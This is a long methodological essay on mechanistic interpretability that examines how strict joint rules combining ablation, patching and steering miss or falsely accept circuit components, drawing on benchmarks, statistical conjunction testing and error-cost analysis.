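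Theory gives some reason to expect redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a result that, when the training data have a hierarchical structure, gradient descent spreads predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate for the loss of one. But in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for backups to the circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After they removed each circuit, the same search method found almost nothing able to replace it in any of four models. They note that this does not rule out a backup spread over many connections.

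### Is a component that fails ablation rightly rejected?

A defender of the strict rule can reply that these rejections are correct. If a behaviour continues without a component, the component is not necessary for that behaviour, and a test of necessity should reject the component.

Whether this is right depends on the claim. To show that a component is *indispensable*, a researcher must show that the behaviour suffers without it, and neither member of an OR arrangement meets that standard. The standard is weaker for claiming only that a component *takes part* in producing the behaviour. If two people each start a fire large enough to burn down a house, both fires help to burn it, even though the house would have burned down with only one of them.

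The same objection would exclude components that few researchers would want to exclude. The head that copies "Nobel" fails denoising because it is not sufficient by itself, but the circuit cannot work without it. If this head can be involved despite failing a test of sufficiency, a member of an OR can be involved despite failing a test of necessity.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish necessity from uniqueness, which favours the strict rule for strong claims. Calling a component *the* mechanism implies both, and each needs separate evidence. They recommend using noising and denoising together as a practical step towards supporting such claims. A researcher who makes such a claim is right to reject a redundant component. The problem arises if the researcher then presents the accepted components as a complete account of what produces the behaviour, because that is a claim about participation.

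An engineer looking for one component to delete can ignore a component that fails ablation, but one who wants to remove a harmful behaviour entirely has to find every member of the OR arrangement, since any member left in place can keep the behaviour going.

### Testing components in groups

Ablating A and B together breaks an OR arrangement, and denoising them together restores an AND arrangement. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows how much can be missed by testing components one at a time. Ye trained ten small networks to sort numbers and ablated components that looked important from their gradients but unimportant when ablated alone. Ablating them individually reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points.

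Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that ratio compares a whole group with one member. Comparing the group with its members' combined losses would give a smaller figure. The effect is clear without a ratio in one network, where ablating the components individually raised accuracy by half a point on average, while ablating them together cut it from 73% to zero.

A group test does not show which members matter. If X is irrelevant, ablating A, B and X breaks the OR, just as ablating A and B does. The researcher can narrow the group by putting one component back at a time. Putting X back changes nothing, but putting back either A or B restores the behaviour, so A and B both matter.

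This works only if the starting group contains every alternative route, and there are too many possible groups to try them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. ACDC avoids trying every group by removing connections one at a time and never putting back those that seem unimportant. In an OR arrangement, if it tests A first, it removes A because B still works, then keeps B because B has become essential. It therefore finds only one of the two, and which one depends on the search order.

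Testing components in groups can also hide effects that cancel out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the score by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so those heads have no single effect that a researcher could compare with a threshold.

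Conditional co-ablation narrows the search by selecting heads whose ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues tested whether these heads completed the circuit by comparing how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 logits without the backups and 0.24 with the eight top-ranked heads added. Adding instead the eight heads whose ablation did the most damage once the name movers were removed reduced the gap to 0.18. But ablating those eight resembled ablating the known backups much less closely, so a circuit can match the full model better on this test while containing the wrong heads.

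Another remedy is to add a component's noising and denoising effects, as in the network-retrieval search. In each of the truth table's three arrangements, A's two effects add up to 1, so a threshold on the sum gives the same result for all three. Chen and colleagues used such a sum in their combined version of ACDC. Across the three search methods, removing circuits found with both interventions damaged GPT-2 small more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone.

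For two components, half of this sum equals the *Shapley value*, which averages a component's effect over the possible orders of removing the components. Gong and colleagues cite a 2020 method that applies this idea to neurons. The Shapley value is 0.5 for both A and B in either the OR or the AND arrangement, so it credits every participant but does not distinguish the two arrangements. With many components, computing it also requires measuring many groups of them.

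## Has the miss rate of a joint rule been measured?

Nobody appears to have measured the miss rate of a rule that combines ablation, patching and steering. Some studies set the components' true roles in advance, but they covered few cases or used a more lenient rule. Others applied strict joint thresholds to components whose true roles were unknown.

### Three ideal tests for a circuit

When Wang and colleagues published the indirect-object circuit in 2022, they judged it on whether it behaved like the full model, whether it left anything out and whether it needed every part. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit has to meet three conditions:

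- *Equivalence*: the circuit running alone outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of randomly added connections.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models, whose true circuits are unknown.

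| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | p-value for independence | Unnecessary connections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always ties | 1.00 | No |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | 3% | 0.67 | No |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |
| Indirect object | 24% | 0.01 | Yes |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | 7% | 0.000 | Yes |

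Both compiled circuits pass all three tests, but none of the four discovered circuits passes all three. According to the caption of the original results table, its ticks mean the opposite, but the appendix and the p-values confirm this reading. The docstring circuit passes minimality in that table but fails it in the appendix.

In the tests described so far, a component passes when the data show a large enough effect. Shi and colleagues instead assume that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if the data contradict that assumption. Each test uses a 5% significance level, so it wrongly rejects an ideal circuit at most 5% of the time. A rule that requires passing three such tests therefore misses an ideal circuit at most 15% of the time, or about 14% if the tests are independent.

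More data makes a nearly ideal circuit more likely to fail. Suppose a circuit truly outscores the model on 35% of prompts, just outside the permitted range. The equivalence test would reject it about 23% of the time with 100 prompts and about 95% of the time with 1,000. The independence test permits no departure from the ideal, so with enough prompts it rejects any circuit whose removal leaves even a little of the model's ability. With few prompts, a poor circuit can pass. The induction data contained only 40 passages, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss such a departure.

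The evidence therefore comes from only two circuits whose truth is known, and both were accepted. One of the three tests could not be run on them, because a compiled circuit always ties with its model. A rule that accepted only 16% of true circuits would still accept both about once in 40 attempts.

Shi and colleagues also ran more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. The induction and docstring circuits matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the other two matched it better than random circuits with 90%. A joint rule built from these comparisons would accept all four circuits that failed the ideal rule.

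Some later work avoids a joint verdict. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports several checks separately because the verdict can depend on the kind of ablation.

### Seven causal cases, all kept

Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, provide a larger count from cases where the correct answer is known. Their protocol, BOUNDED-RS, tests whether a model uses a particular internal signal, such as a record of who did what to whom in a sentence. They assembled 41 cases whose answers they knew by construction. The model used the signal in seven of them and did not use it in the other 34.

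| Basis for saying that the model uses the signal | True cases kept | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher can decode the signal | 7 of 7 | 13 of 34 |
| Intervening on the signal has an effect | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
| Full protocol | 7 of 7 | 1 of 34 |

The full protocol also abstained on six cases, all of them among the 34.

This result is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. A rule with a true sensitivity of 59% would keep all seven about once in 40 attempts (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025), so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 59% to 100%. Even the two simpler rules kept all seven, so the cases seem to have been easy, and we can learn little from them about how many more true cases a stricter rule would lose.

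BOUNDED-RS is also not an all-must-pass rule. A claim of causal use requires that the signal be decodable and that the evidence pass certain validity checks, but any one of three kinds of intervention evidence can be enough:

- transferring the signal between matched sentences
- removing the signal
- restoring the signal where the model has difficulty

If each of the three kinds of causal test had a sensitivity of 0.7 and passes were independent, 97% of the components that matter would pass at least one test (1 − 0.3³), but only 34% would pass all three (0.7³).

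Other results from the same study suggest that the difference matters. In one series of six modified models, Cao and Wang's protocol classified every case as causal use based on transfer alone. Removal did no better than the strongest control, and there was no evidence from restoration, so a rule that required passing every test would have rejected all six. In a separate check, three detectors for signals spread across many directions all failed the removal test on known positive cases. The detectors may be at fault, and Cao and Wang do not report the number of individual misses.

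### Planted circuits

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for another purpose, allows at least a rough estimate of a joint rule's miss rate. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained small transformers to carry out known programs in chosen components, and penalised the network during training whenever intervening on any other component changed its answer. The resulting networks have known circuits, and their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than a compiled network's do.

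For their 16 main models, they report how often the answer changed when they replaced the activity of a component in the planted circuit with its activity on another input, with its average, or with zero. The published ranges include the weakest component in each circuit, so we can count the models whose *whole* circuit passes at a given threshold. The last column gives the number expected if passes were independent across models.

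| Share of answers that must change | Other input | Average | Zero | All three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 20% | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 |

The joint rule accepts 12 of the 16 circuits at the lowest threshold and five at the highest. At 50%, every circuit that passes with zero also passes the other two tests, so the joint rule accepts as many circuits as the zero test alone. Multiplying the three separate pass rates would predict fewer than two circuits. The tests are positively dependent, as one would expect when all three disrupt the same component.

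Different replacement values still sometimes give sharply different results. In a model that flags spam by looking for keywords, replacing a planted component's activity with its activity on another input changed the model's answer every time. Replacing it with the average changed the answer 22% of the time, and replacing it with zero never did. A rule that included zero-ablation would reject this circuit at any threshold above zero.

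These counts probably understate the joint sensitivity for components (the share of single components that pass), because one weak component is enough to fail a whole model. The labels may also be imperfect. In one failed model, which was trained to copy its input, a planted component had no effect when its activity came from another input, so it is debatable whether that component is responsible for anything.

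Components in ordinary networks are probably harder to detect. In the benchmark's indirect-object model, replacing the activity of the median planted component changed the answer 99% of the time. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues ran the same test on the known circuit in GPT-2 small, where the median was 1.4% and three-quarters of the components were at or below 2.4%. Part of this gap comes from the score, which counts an effect only when the model's answer changes, but they also suggest the circuit in GPT-2 small is more spread out or more redundant.

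The training method also removes some of the redundancy that causes misses. For 69 models added later, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues intervened on several components outside the circuit at once to discourage backups. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means the benchmark underrepresents one of the main causes of structural misses. The models and labels are public, so anyone could add denoising and steering tests and count the results for each component.

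### Strict thresholds where the truth is unknown

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, required a set of attention heads to pass both a removal test and a recovery test. They gave the language model Pythia-410M long strings with different numbers of the symbols B and C, and measured how the counts changed the model's preference between the words "various" and "successful". For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they searched for a set of up to 12 heads that carried this effect. Ablating the set had to remove at least 85% of the effect, and replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite count had to reproduce the effect with a score of at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match.

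| Order of symbols | Heads in the set | Removal | Recovery | Removal by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| C first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

The set for strings that start with C fails the rule, but ablating it removes about two-thirds of the effect, 15 times as much as ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers. These heads are therefore very likely involved in the count effect. The search may have missed other heads that produce the rest of the effect, or the 12-head limit may have been too low. In either case, the rule would be rejecting heads that are responsible for part of the effect. But we can't count them as misses without knowing which individual heads are responsible.

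The results also depend on how many ways the researcher intervenes. In a separate run with more precise arithmetic, Li and colleagues tried eight variants of the intervention. The lowest removal scores for the four orderings were 0.81, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.71. A rule requiring 0.85 under every variant would have rejected all four sets.

They then kept the selected heads fixed and tried 256 pairs of answer words with each ordering. Only 6.0% of these 1,024 combinations passed both thresholds. Li and colleagues point out that the heads can still have an effect when a combination fails. Some of the failures may be correct rejections, because the model could use different heads to choose between different words.

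Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, proposed two further criteria, which together would reject most of the circuits they studied. A circuit is *consistent* if the same components matter across examples of a task, and *specific* if removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They studied six tasks in five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole layers of neurons, about 89% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's shared circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but the shared circuit covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. These figures come from one of their two methods for finding circuits.

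A layer that every task needs can be responsible for all of them. Requiring specificity rejects such a layer because it is not specific to one behaviour, even though it takes part in that behaviour. This result therefore does not necessarily show a high miss rate.

### What a failed test is allowed to mean

When the truth is unknown, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, limits what a failure can establish. The study tests whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

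Eftekharizadeh then located a direction in activation space that recorded which option the cue had named, and edited it to see whether the explanation changed. The main criterion had three conditions, and a result had to meet all of them:

1. The edit's effect had to differ reliably from zero.
2. A control direction, which carried no information about the cue, had to reproduce less than half of that effect.
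3. The control's own effect had to be close to zero.

No result from the three main models met the criterion. In one of them, editing the cue direction had a clear effect, but editing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. A fourth model met the criterion for one of the two kinds of edit, but the edits along the cue direction were roughly three to twelve times larger than the control edits, which could explain the difference.

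When a test fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use is "not established". The information could still reach the explanation through another direction or through components that the experiment did not touch. In the study's positive control, the same general method found 24 of 476 components in one model that recovered 91% of the effect of a different cue on the model's answer. This shows that the method can find a large effect on an answer, but not that it could find an effect on an explanation as small as those in the main experiment, where the largest was 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue.

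The planned tests had simulated powers of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.86 in the three main models. If the results were independent, a rule that required a pass in all three would have a joint power of only 0.78. It would miss an effect of the assumed size more than a fifth of the time, even if the effect existed in every model.

A rejection is stronger evidence against a component when the rule's joint sensitivity is higher. Suppose a component has a 50% chance of being responsible, and the rule accepts 1% of components that are not. If the rule's joint sensitivity is 0.40, a rejected component still has a 38% chance of being responsible, compared with 5% if the sensitivity is 0.95. Without an estimate of sensitivity, a rejected component is best described as "not established".

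### Running every test on every component

The most direct way to measure joint sensitivity is to plant known components and count how many pass every test. The planted components should include weak ones, pairs that back each other up and pairs that work only together, because almost any rule would do well on strong, separate components. If the true joint sensitivity is about 0.4, roughly 90 independent components would give an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Components in the same network are not fully independent, so the sample should be larger and spread over several networks.

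A smaller version works as a positive control in an ordinary study. The researcher adds a component with a known role to the network being studied, then runs the same tests on it as on the other components, with the same prompts and thresholds. Repeating this with added components whose effects differ in size shows how small an effect the joint rule can detect.

The researcher needs to run every test on every planted component, including those that have already failed a test, because otherwise the later tests have results only for components that passed the earlier ones. In the earlier example, where half of the responsible components were easy to detect and half were hard, each test had a sensitivity of 0.65, but 79% of the responsible components that passed the first test also passed the second. A researcher who ran the second test only on those components would overestimate its sensitivity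 by 14 percentage points.

The bias can also overstate a test's miss rate. In the earlier example with equal numbers of components in OR and AND arrangements, restoration finds half of all the components, but only about 10% of those that pass removal. A researcher who looked only at the second figure might conclude that restoration is a very poor test, even though it finds the components that removal misses.

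The later test's pass rate among components that passed the earlier test belongs in the chain rule, but it misleads when used to describe the later test alone or to predict the result of combining that test with others. The staged search by Kadir and colleagues has this limitation because they never patched heads that failed the ablation screen.

### Estimating misses from agreement

If nobody knows which components are responsible, the agreement between tests can still provide an estimate. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry a mark. Let $n_A$ components pass ablation, $n_B$ pass steering and $n_{AB}$ pass both. If neither test accepts irrelevant components, and passes are independent among the responsible ones, then

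$$\hat{s}_A = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_B}, \qquad \hat{s}_B = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}, \qquad \hat{m} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the estimated number of responsible components, including those that both tests missed. The steering passes act as a sample of responsible components on which to measure ablation, and the ablation passes do the same for steering.

Suppose 20 components are actually responsible, of which 14 pass ablation and 10 pass steering. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number that pass both.

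| Pass both | Estimated number responsible | Estimated joint sensitivity | True joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (as independence predicts) | 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 9 (the tests share misses) | 15.6 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 5 (the tests have different misses) | 28 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

When the tests tend to miss the same components, those components don't appear in the data, so the rule seems to miss fewer components than it does. This is a serious weakness, because a component with a small effect or a strong backup may fail several tests for the same reason.

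With three tests, the estimate can also allow for false passes. There are eight patterns of passing and failing, and their shares must add up to 1, so seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of components that are responsible, the three sensitivities and the three false-pass rates. Statisticians call this approach *latent class analysis*. It assumes that the test results are independent of one another among the responsible components and, separately, among the irrelevant ones. Three tests leave no data to check that assumption. Four tests supply 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which allows a partial check.

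Li and Subramani's results show how easily such an estimate can go wrong. Their two methods for finding circuits agreed poorly on the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and layers. If the two circuits were the same size, each would share about 37% of its components with the other. The formulas above would then give a sensitivity of 0.37 for each method and a joint sensitivity of 0.14 for a rule that requires both.

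But there is little reason to trust those figures. Both methods select a fixed share of the network for each example, whether or not that many components are responsible, so some of the disagreement is probably over components that should not have been selected. One method's circuits for two different tasks also overlapped more (a Jaccard index of 0.56) than the two methods' circuits for the same task. Much of what that method selects may therefore be an artifact of the method, or components that every task needs.

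### When every reported component passes

A paper may report that every component it describes passed every test. This looks like strong support, but it can be a sign of selection if the tests have only moderate power. Suppose a paper presents five components that each passed three tests, and the power of each test is about 0.7. If those five were the only candidates and all the results were independent, the chance of 15 passes in a row would be

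$$0.7^{15} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 210. Real components of this kind should fail some of the tests. On average, 4.5 of the 15 results would be failures.

One explanation is that the researchers tested more candidates and reported only the successes. With a joint power of 0.34, they would need about 15 responsible components for five to pass every test. They may also have tried several thresholds, sets of prompts or steering strengths and kept those that gave a pass. Neither explanation implies dishonesty, since researchers naturally write about the components that passed.

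The perfect record could also have innocent explanations. If the three tests always agree about a component, the 15 results count as only five independent ones, and the chance that all of them are passes rises to 17%. The power may also be higher than 0.7. At a power of 0.95, 15 independent tests would all pass 46% of the time.

The estimate of power should come from fresh prompts. Chance tends to inflate the measured effects of components selected for passing, so calculating power from the published effects makes a perfect record look less surprising than it should. Smaller effects on new prompts would reveal this. Li and colleagues evaluated their heads on separate batches, but three of the four orderings used fixed prompts, so the selection and evaluation batches repeated the same inputs. High scores on those orderings do not show that the selected heads would pass on other prompts.

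This argument does not apply to a paper that openly accepts only components that pass every test. The rule guarantees a perfect record among the accepted components, so that record is not evidence of hidden selection. To judge how strict the selection was, readers need the number of candidates and the result of every test on each one.

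## What does the rule gain in return for the components it misses?

Each added test also removes components that are not responsible, and at first it removes them much faster than it removes the responsible ones. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 components, of which 20 are responsible. Ablation again has a sensitivity of 0.7, patching 0.9 and steering 0.6. Each test also has a *false-pass rate* of 5%, meaning that it accepts 5% of the 980 components that are not responsible. If the results are independent within each group, the average numbers are:

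| Tests required | Responsible and accepted | Not responsible but accepted | Share of the accepted set that is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Ablation and patching | 12.6 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Ablation, patching and steering | 7.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

Ablation rejects 95% of the irrelevant components, but most of the components that pass are still irrelevant, because irrelevant components outnumber responsible ones by 49 to 1. Adding patching removes about 47 of the irrelevant components that passed and loses 1.4 responsible ones. Adding steering then removes only 2.3 more irrelevant components and loses five responsible ones. Steering rejects irrelevant components at the same rate as patching, but few are left by then.

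### A false pass that another test exposes

The best-documented false pass is the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that records which name comes first in the sentence, once in a layer of neurons that contributes little to the task and once in the *residual stream*, the running total of activity that all layers add to. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

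| What they patched | Neuron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that site | −8% | 124% |
| The direction they found | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without the part that has no effect on later layers | 14% | 128% |

Without its disconnected part, the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, but the direction in the neuron layer lost most of its effect. Patching the whole neuron layer also slightly helped the model. A researcher who looked only at the middle row would conclude that both directions carry the name order.

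A network with three hidden units illustrates the mechanism. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning that it would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

If the input is 1 and we patch in activity from a run with an input of 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would if this direction carried the input.

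Ablation and steering along the same direction would not reveal the mistake. Zeroing the direction changes the units to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output from 1 to 0, and steering along it changes the output in proportion to the amount of steering. The direction passes all three tests because each test activates the dormant unit. Setting both of the first two units to zero would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay at 1.

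Researchers dispute whether such a direction should be called false. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the axes used to describe its hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. For GPT-2 small, the whole-layer result still seems hard to reconcile with a claim that the neuron layer normally carries the name order.

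### Why false passes may not multiply

The three-unit network passes every test because the interventions all create activity that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activity for one class of input fills a disc of radius 1. Patching one coordinate between two points on the edge can produce a point outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces points outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

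They also found unnatural activity after three widely used kinds of intervention on real networks. The resulting claims may still be right, because some of these departures from normal activity have no effect on later layers. Others activate hidden pathways that can produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. If ablation, patching and steering all push a component outside its normal range, it may wrongly pass all three tests.

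General-purpose components cause a different problem. Suppose ten of the 980 irrelevant components keep the model's text fluent but play no part in choosing between "Mary" and "John". Ablating any one damages everything the model does, including its preference for the right name, so all ten pass the ablation test every time. Only patching and steering can rule them out. If each component passes each of those two tests half the time, the rule accepts 2.5 of them on average, and the total number of false passes rises from 0.1 to 2.6.

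The separate false-pass rates would be 6.0% for ablation and 5.5% for each of the other tests. Multiplying them would predict only 0.17 false passes, so they would give little warning of false passes under the full rule. Matched prompts would help the patching test, because a component that supports fluency should have nearly the same activity on both prompts in a pair.

In the worst case, the same 49 irrelevant components pass every test. The full rule would then accept 7.6 responsible components and 49 irrelevant ones, which is a worse list than ablation alone gives.

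### What the rule guarantees without independence

Statisticians call a rule that requires every test to succeed an *intersection-union test*. The *level* of a single test, written α, is the highest chance that it passes a component whose true effect in that test is too small to count. If each test has level α, the rule has at most an α chance of passing a component whose true effect is too small in at least one test, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

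If a component lacks a real effect in at least one test, the rule accepts it only if it passes that test anyway. This happens with probability at most α, and requiring it to pass the other tests can only lower the probability that the rule accepts it.

No better guarantee holds in general. If the component's effects in all the other tests are so strong that it always passes them, its chance of acceptance can be as high as α. With three independent tests at a 5% level, the chances are:

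| Tests in which the component has no real effect | Chance of acceptance if it always passes the rest |
|---|---|
| One | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% |
| All three | 0.0125% |

*Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* reports the same pattern in simulated drug trials with two outcomes. When the outcomes were almost independent, a drug that improved neither passed both tests in 0.1% of trials, but a drug that improved only one passed both in 4.1%. At a correlation of 0.9, the rates were 3.1% and 4.6%.

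*Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) attributes the low power of partial conjunction tests to guarding against a worst case in which the real effects are infinitely strong, which it describes as generally unrealistic. This case is less far-fetched in interpretability. Ablating a component that the whole model depends on has an enormous effect, so the component's chance of passing the ablation test is close to 1.

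The guarantee applies to only one component at a time, so a 5% level still allows an average of 49 false passes among 980 irrelevant components. It also covers only sampling errors. The misleading direction in the three-unit network has a real effect in every test, so more data would make its acceptance more certain.

### No effect anywhere, or no effect somewhere

The guarantee concerns components that lack a real effect in at least one test. A researcher could instead ask only for protection against components that have no effect in any test. These are two different *null hypotheses*, meaning the claims that the data must contradict before the researcher accepts a component:

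- The *global null* is that the component has no effect in any test. Rejecting it shows an effect in at least one.
- The *conjunction null* is that the component has no effect in at least one test. Rejecting it shows an effect in every one.

Brain-imaging researchers argued over this choice in 2005. They often look for a *conjunction*, meaning areas that are active in both task A and task B. SPM, a widely used program for analysing brain scans, took the weakest result at each point in the brain and compared it with the value expected under the global null.

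Requiring every test to be passed allows a looser cutoff for each one. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. If there is no effect in any of k independent tests, all k p-values fall below a cutoff c with probability cᵏ. To keep that probability at or below 5%, c can be as high as the k-th root of 0.05, which is 0.368 for three tests. *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics* gives this cutoff in its search for differences common to three datasets, although it reported its results at much stricter cutoffs.

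In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (2005), Nichols, Brett and colleagues objected that such a result shows only that at least one effect is real. They surveyed published studies and found that researchers very often misread it as evidence for all of them. They argued that researchers can claim an area responds to both A and B only if each result is significant by the usual standard. Researchers can check this by thresholding each brain map separately and keeping the places where the maps overlap. This works even if the tests are dependent.

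Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) accepted in *Conjunction revisited* that the old test did not control false positives for a claim about every effect. But they called the replacement very conservative, especially when researchers test many places at once, and said that a claim about every effect is generally unnecessary. If all the comparisons test the same treatment, they considered it enough to show at least one effect. If the comparisons differ, they proposed an intermediate claim of more than u effects, where u is the number of comparisons that share some effect of no interest.

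Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016) give the formula for such intermediate claims in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*. A claim of at least v effects among k independent tests requires the largest p-value, raised to the power k − v + 1, to be below 0.05. The next table applies this formula to three tests, each with a statistical power of 0.80 at the usual 5% cutoff.

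| Claim | Cutoff for every p-value | Accepted with three real effects | Accepted with two very strong effects and no third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one effect | 0.368 | 95% | 37% |
| At least two effects | 0.224 | 88% | 22% |
| Three effects | 0.05 | 51% | 5% |

The strict cutoff nearly halves the chance of accepting a component with three real effects, compared with the loosest cutoff. But the loosest cutoff could accept a component with only two real effects more than a third of the time, and a researcher who then claimed all three would be wrong.

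Correcting for the number of components makes the rule miss many more of the components that matter. To keep the chance of even one false pass among 1,000 components below 5%, a simple correction sets each test's significance level at 0.00005. With the same number of prompts, the power of each test falls from 0.80 to 0.08, and a component that matters has about a one in 2,000 chance of passing all three.

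The looser cutoffs also require the tests to be independent. If three tests shared all their errors, a component with no effect in any of them would pass all three at the 0.368 cutoff 37% of the time instead of 5%. This is a serious weakness because interpretability tests often share prompts and a score.

### Which null fits which claim

Claiming that a component is necessary, sufficient and steerable requires rejecting the conjunction null, the hypothesis that at least one of these three effects is absent. The all-must-pass rule with ordinary cutoffs is the right way to do that. A component that fails one test may still be responsible, but the researcher has no basis for making the full claim about it.

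Claiming that a component is involved requires less evidence. One real effect is enough if the test can be trusted, so the appropriate null hypothesis is the global null, that none of the effects is real. Keeping the all-must-pass rule but loosening its cutoffs is a poor way to test for involvement. For example, ablating a component in an OR arrangement has no effect, so the component can pass that test only by chance. If the other two tests each have a power of 0.80 at the usual cutoff, requiring every p-value to fall below 0.368 accepts the component only 36% of the time, and unlimited data would raise that to just 37%.

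Requiring *any* p-value to fall below 0.017 also limits the chance of accepting a component with no effects to 5%, if the tests are independent. This rule accepts the OR component 87% of the time, and more data would bring that close to 100%. Winkler and colleagues likewise warn that the loosened version is an inconsistent test of the global null, meaning its power need not approach 1 as the data grow.

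A single success counts only if the test is sound, since a misleading direction can have a real patching effect, as the one in GPT-2 small did. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a role in the mechanism. For stronger evidence, they look for controls, including tests of alternative pathways.

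### What each error costs

Neither null accounts for how much harm an error does. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that ignoring this harm is a mistake when deciding whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. Lindley treated the question as a decision in which errors lead to losses, and found that even in a simple trial the result differed seriously from that of ordinary significance tests.

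The same approach works for the 1,000 components. Adding patching to ablation is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false pass. Adding steering is worthwhile only if a false pass is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a miss. The table gives the total harm from errors for three purposes, using invented weights for misses and false passes and assuming the tests are independent.

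| Rule | Publishing a mechanism (false pass 10, miss 1) | Editing a model (false pass 1, miss 1) | Finding every harmful component (false pass 1, miss 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass any one of the three tests | 1,398 | 140 | **152** |
| Pass ablation | 496 | 55 | 349 |
| Pass ablation and patching | 32 | **9.9** | 372 |
| Pass all three | **14** | 12.6 | 622 |

When a researcher publishes a mechanism, a false pass does more damage than a missed component because other people may build on it. Later work can add a missed component, as long as the paper does not present its list as complete. The full rule therefore works best for published mechanisms. In the BOUNDED-RS study, strictness removed most of the false claims with no measurable drawback.

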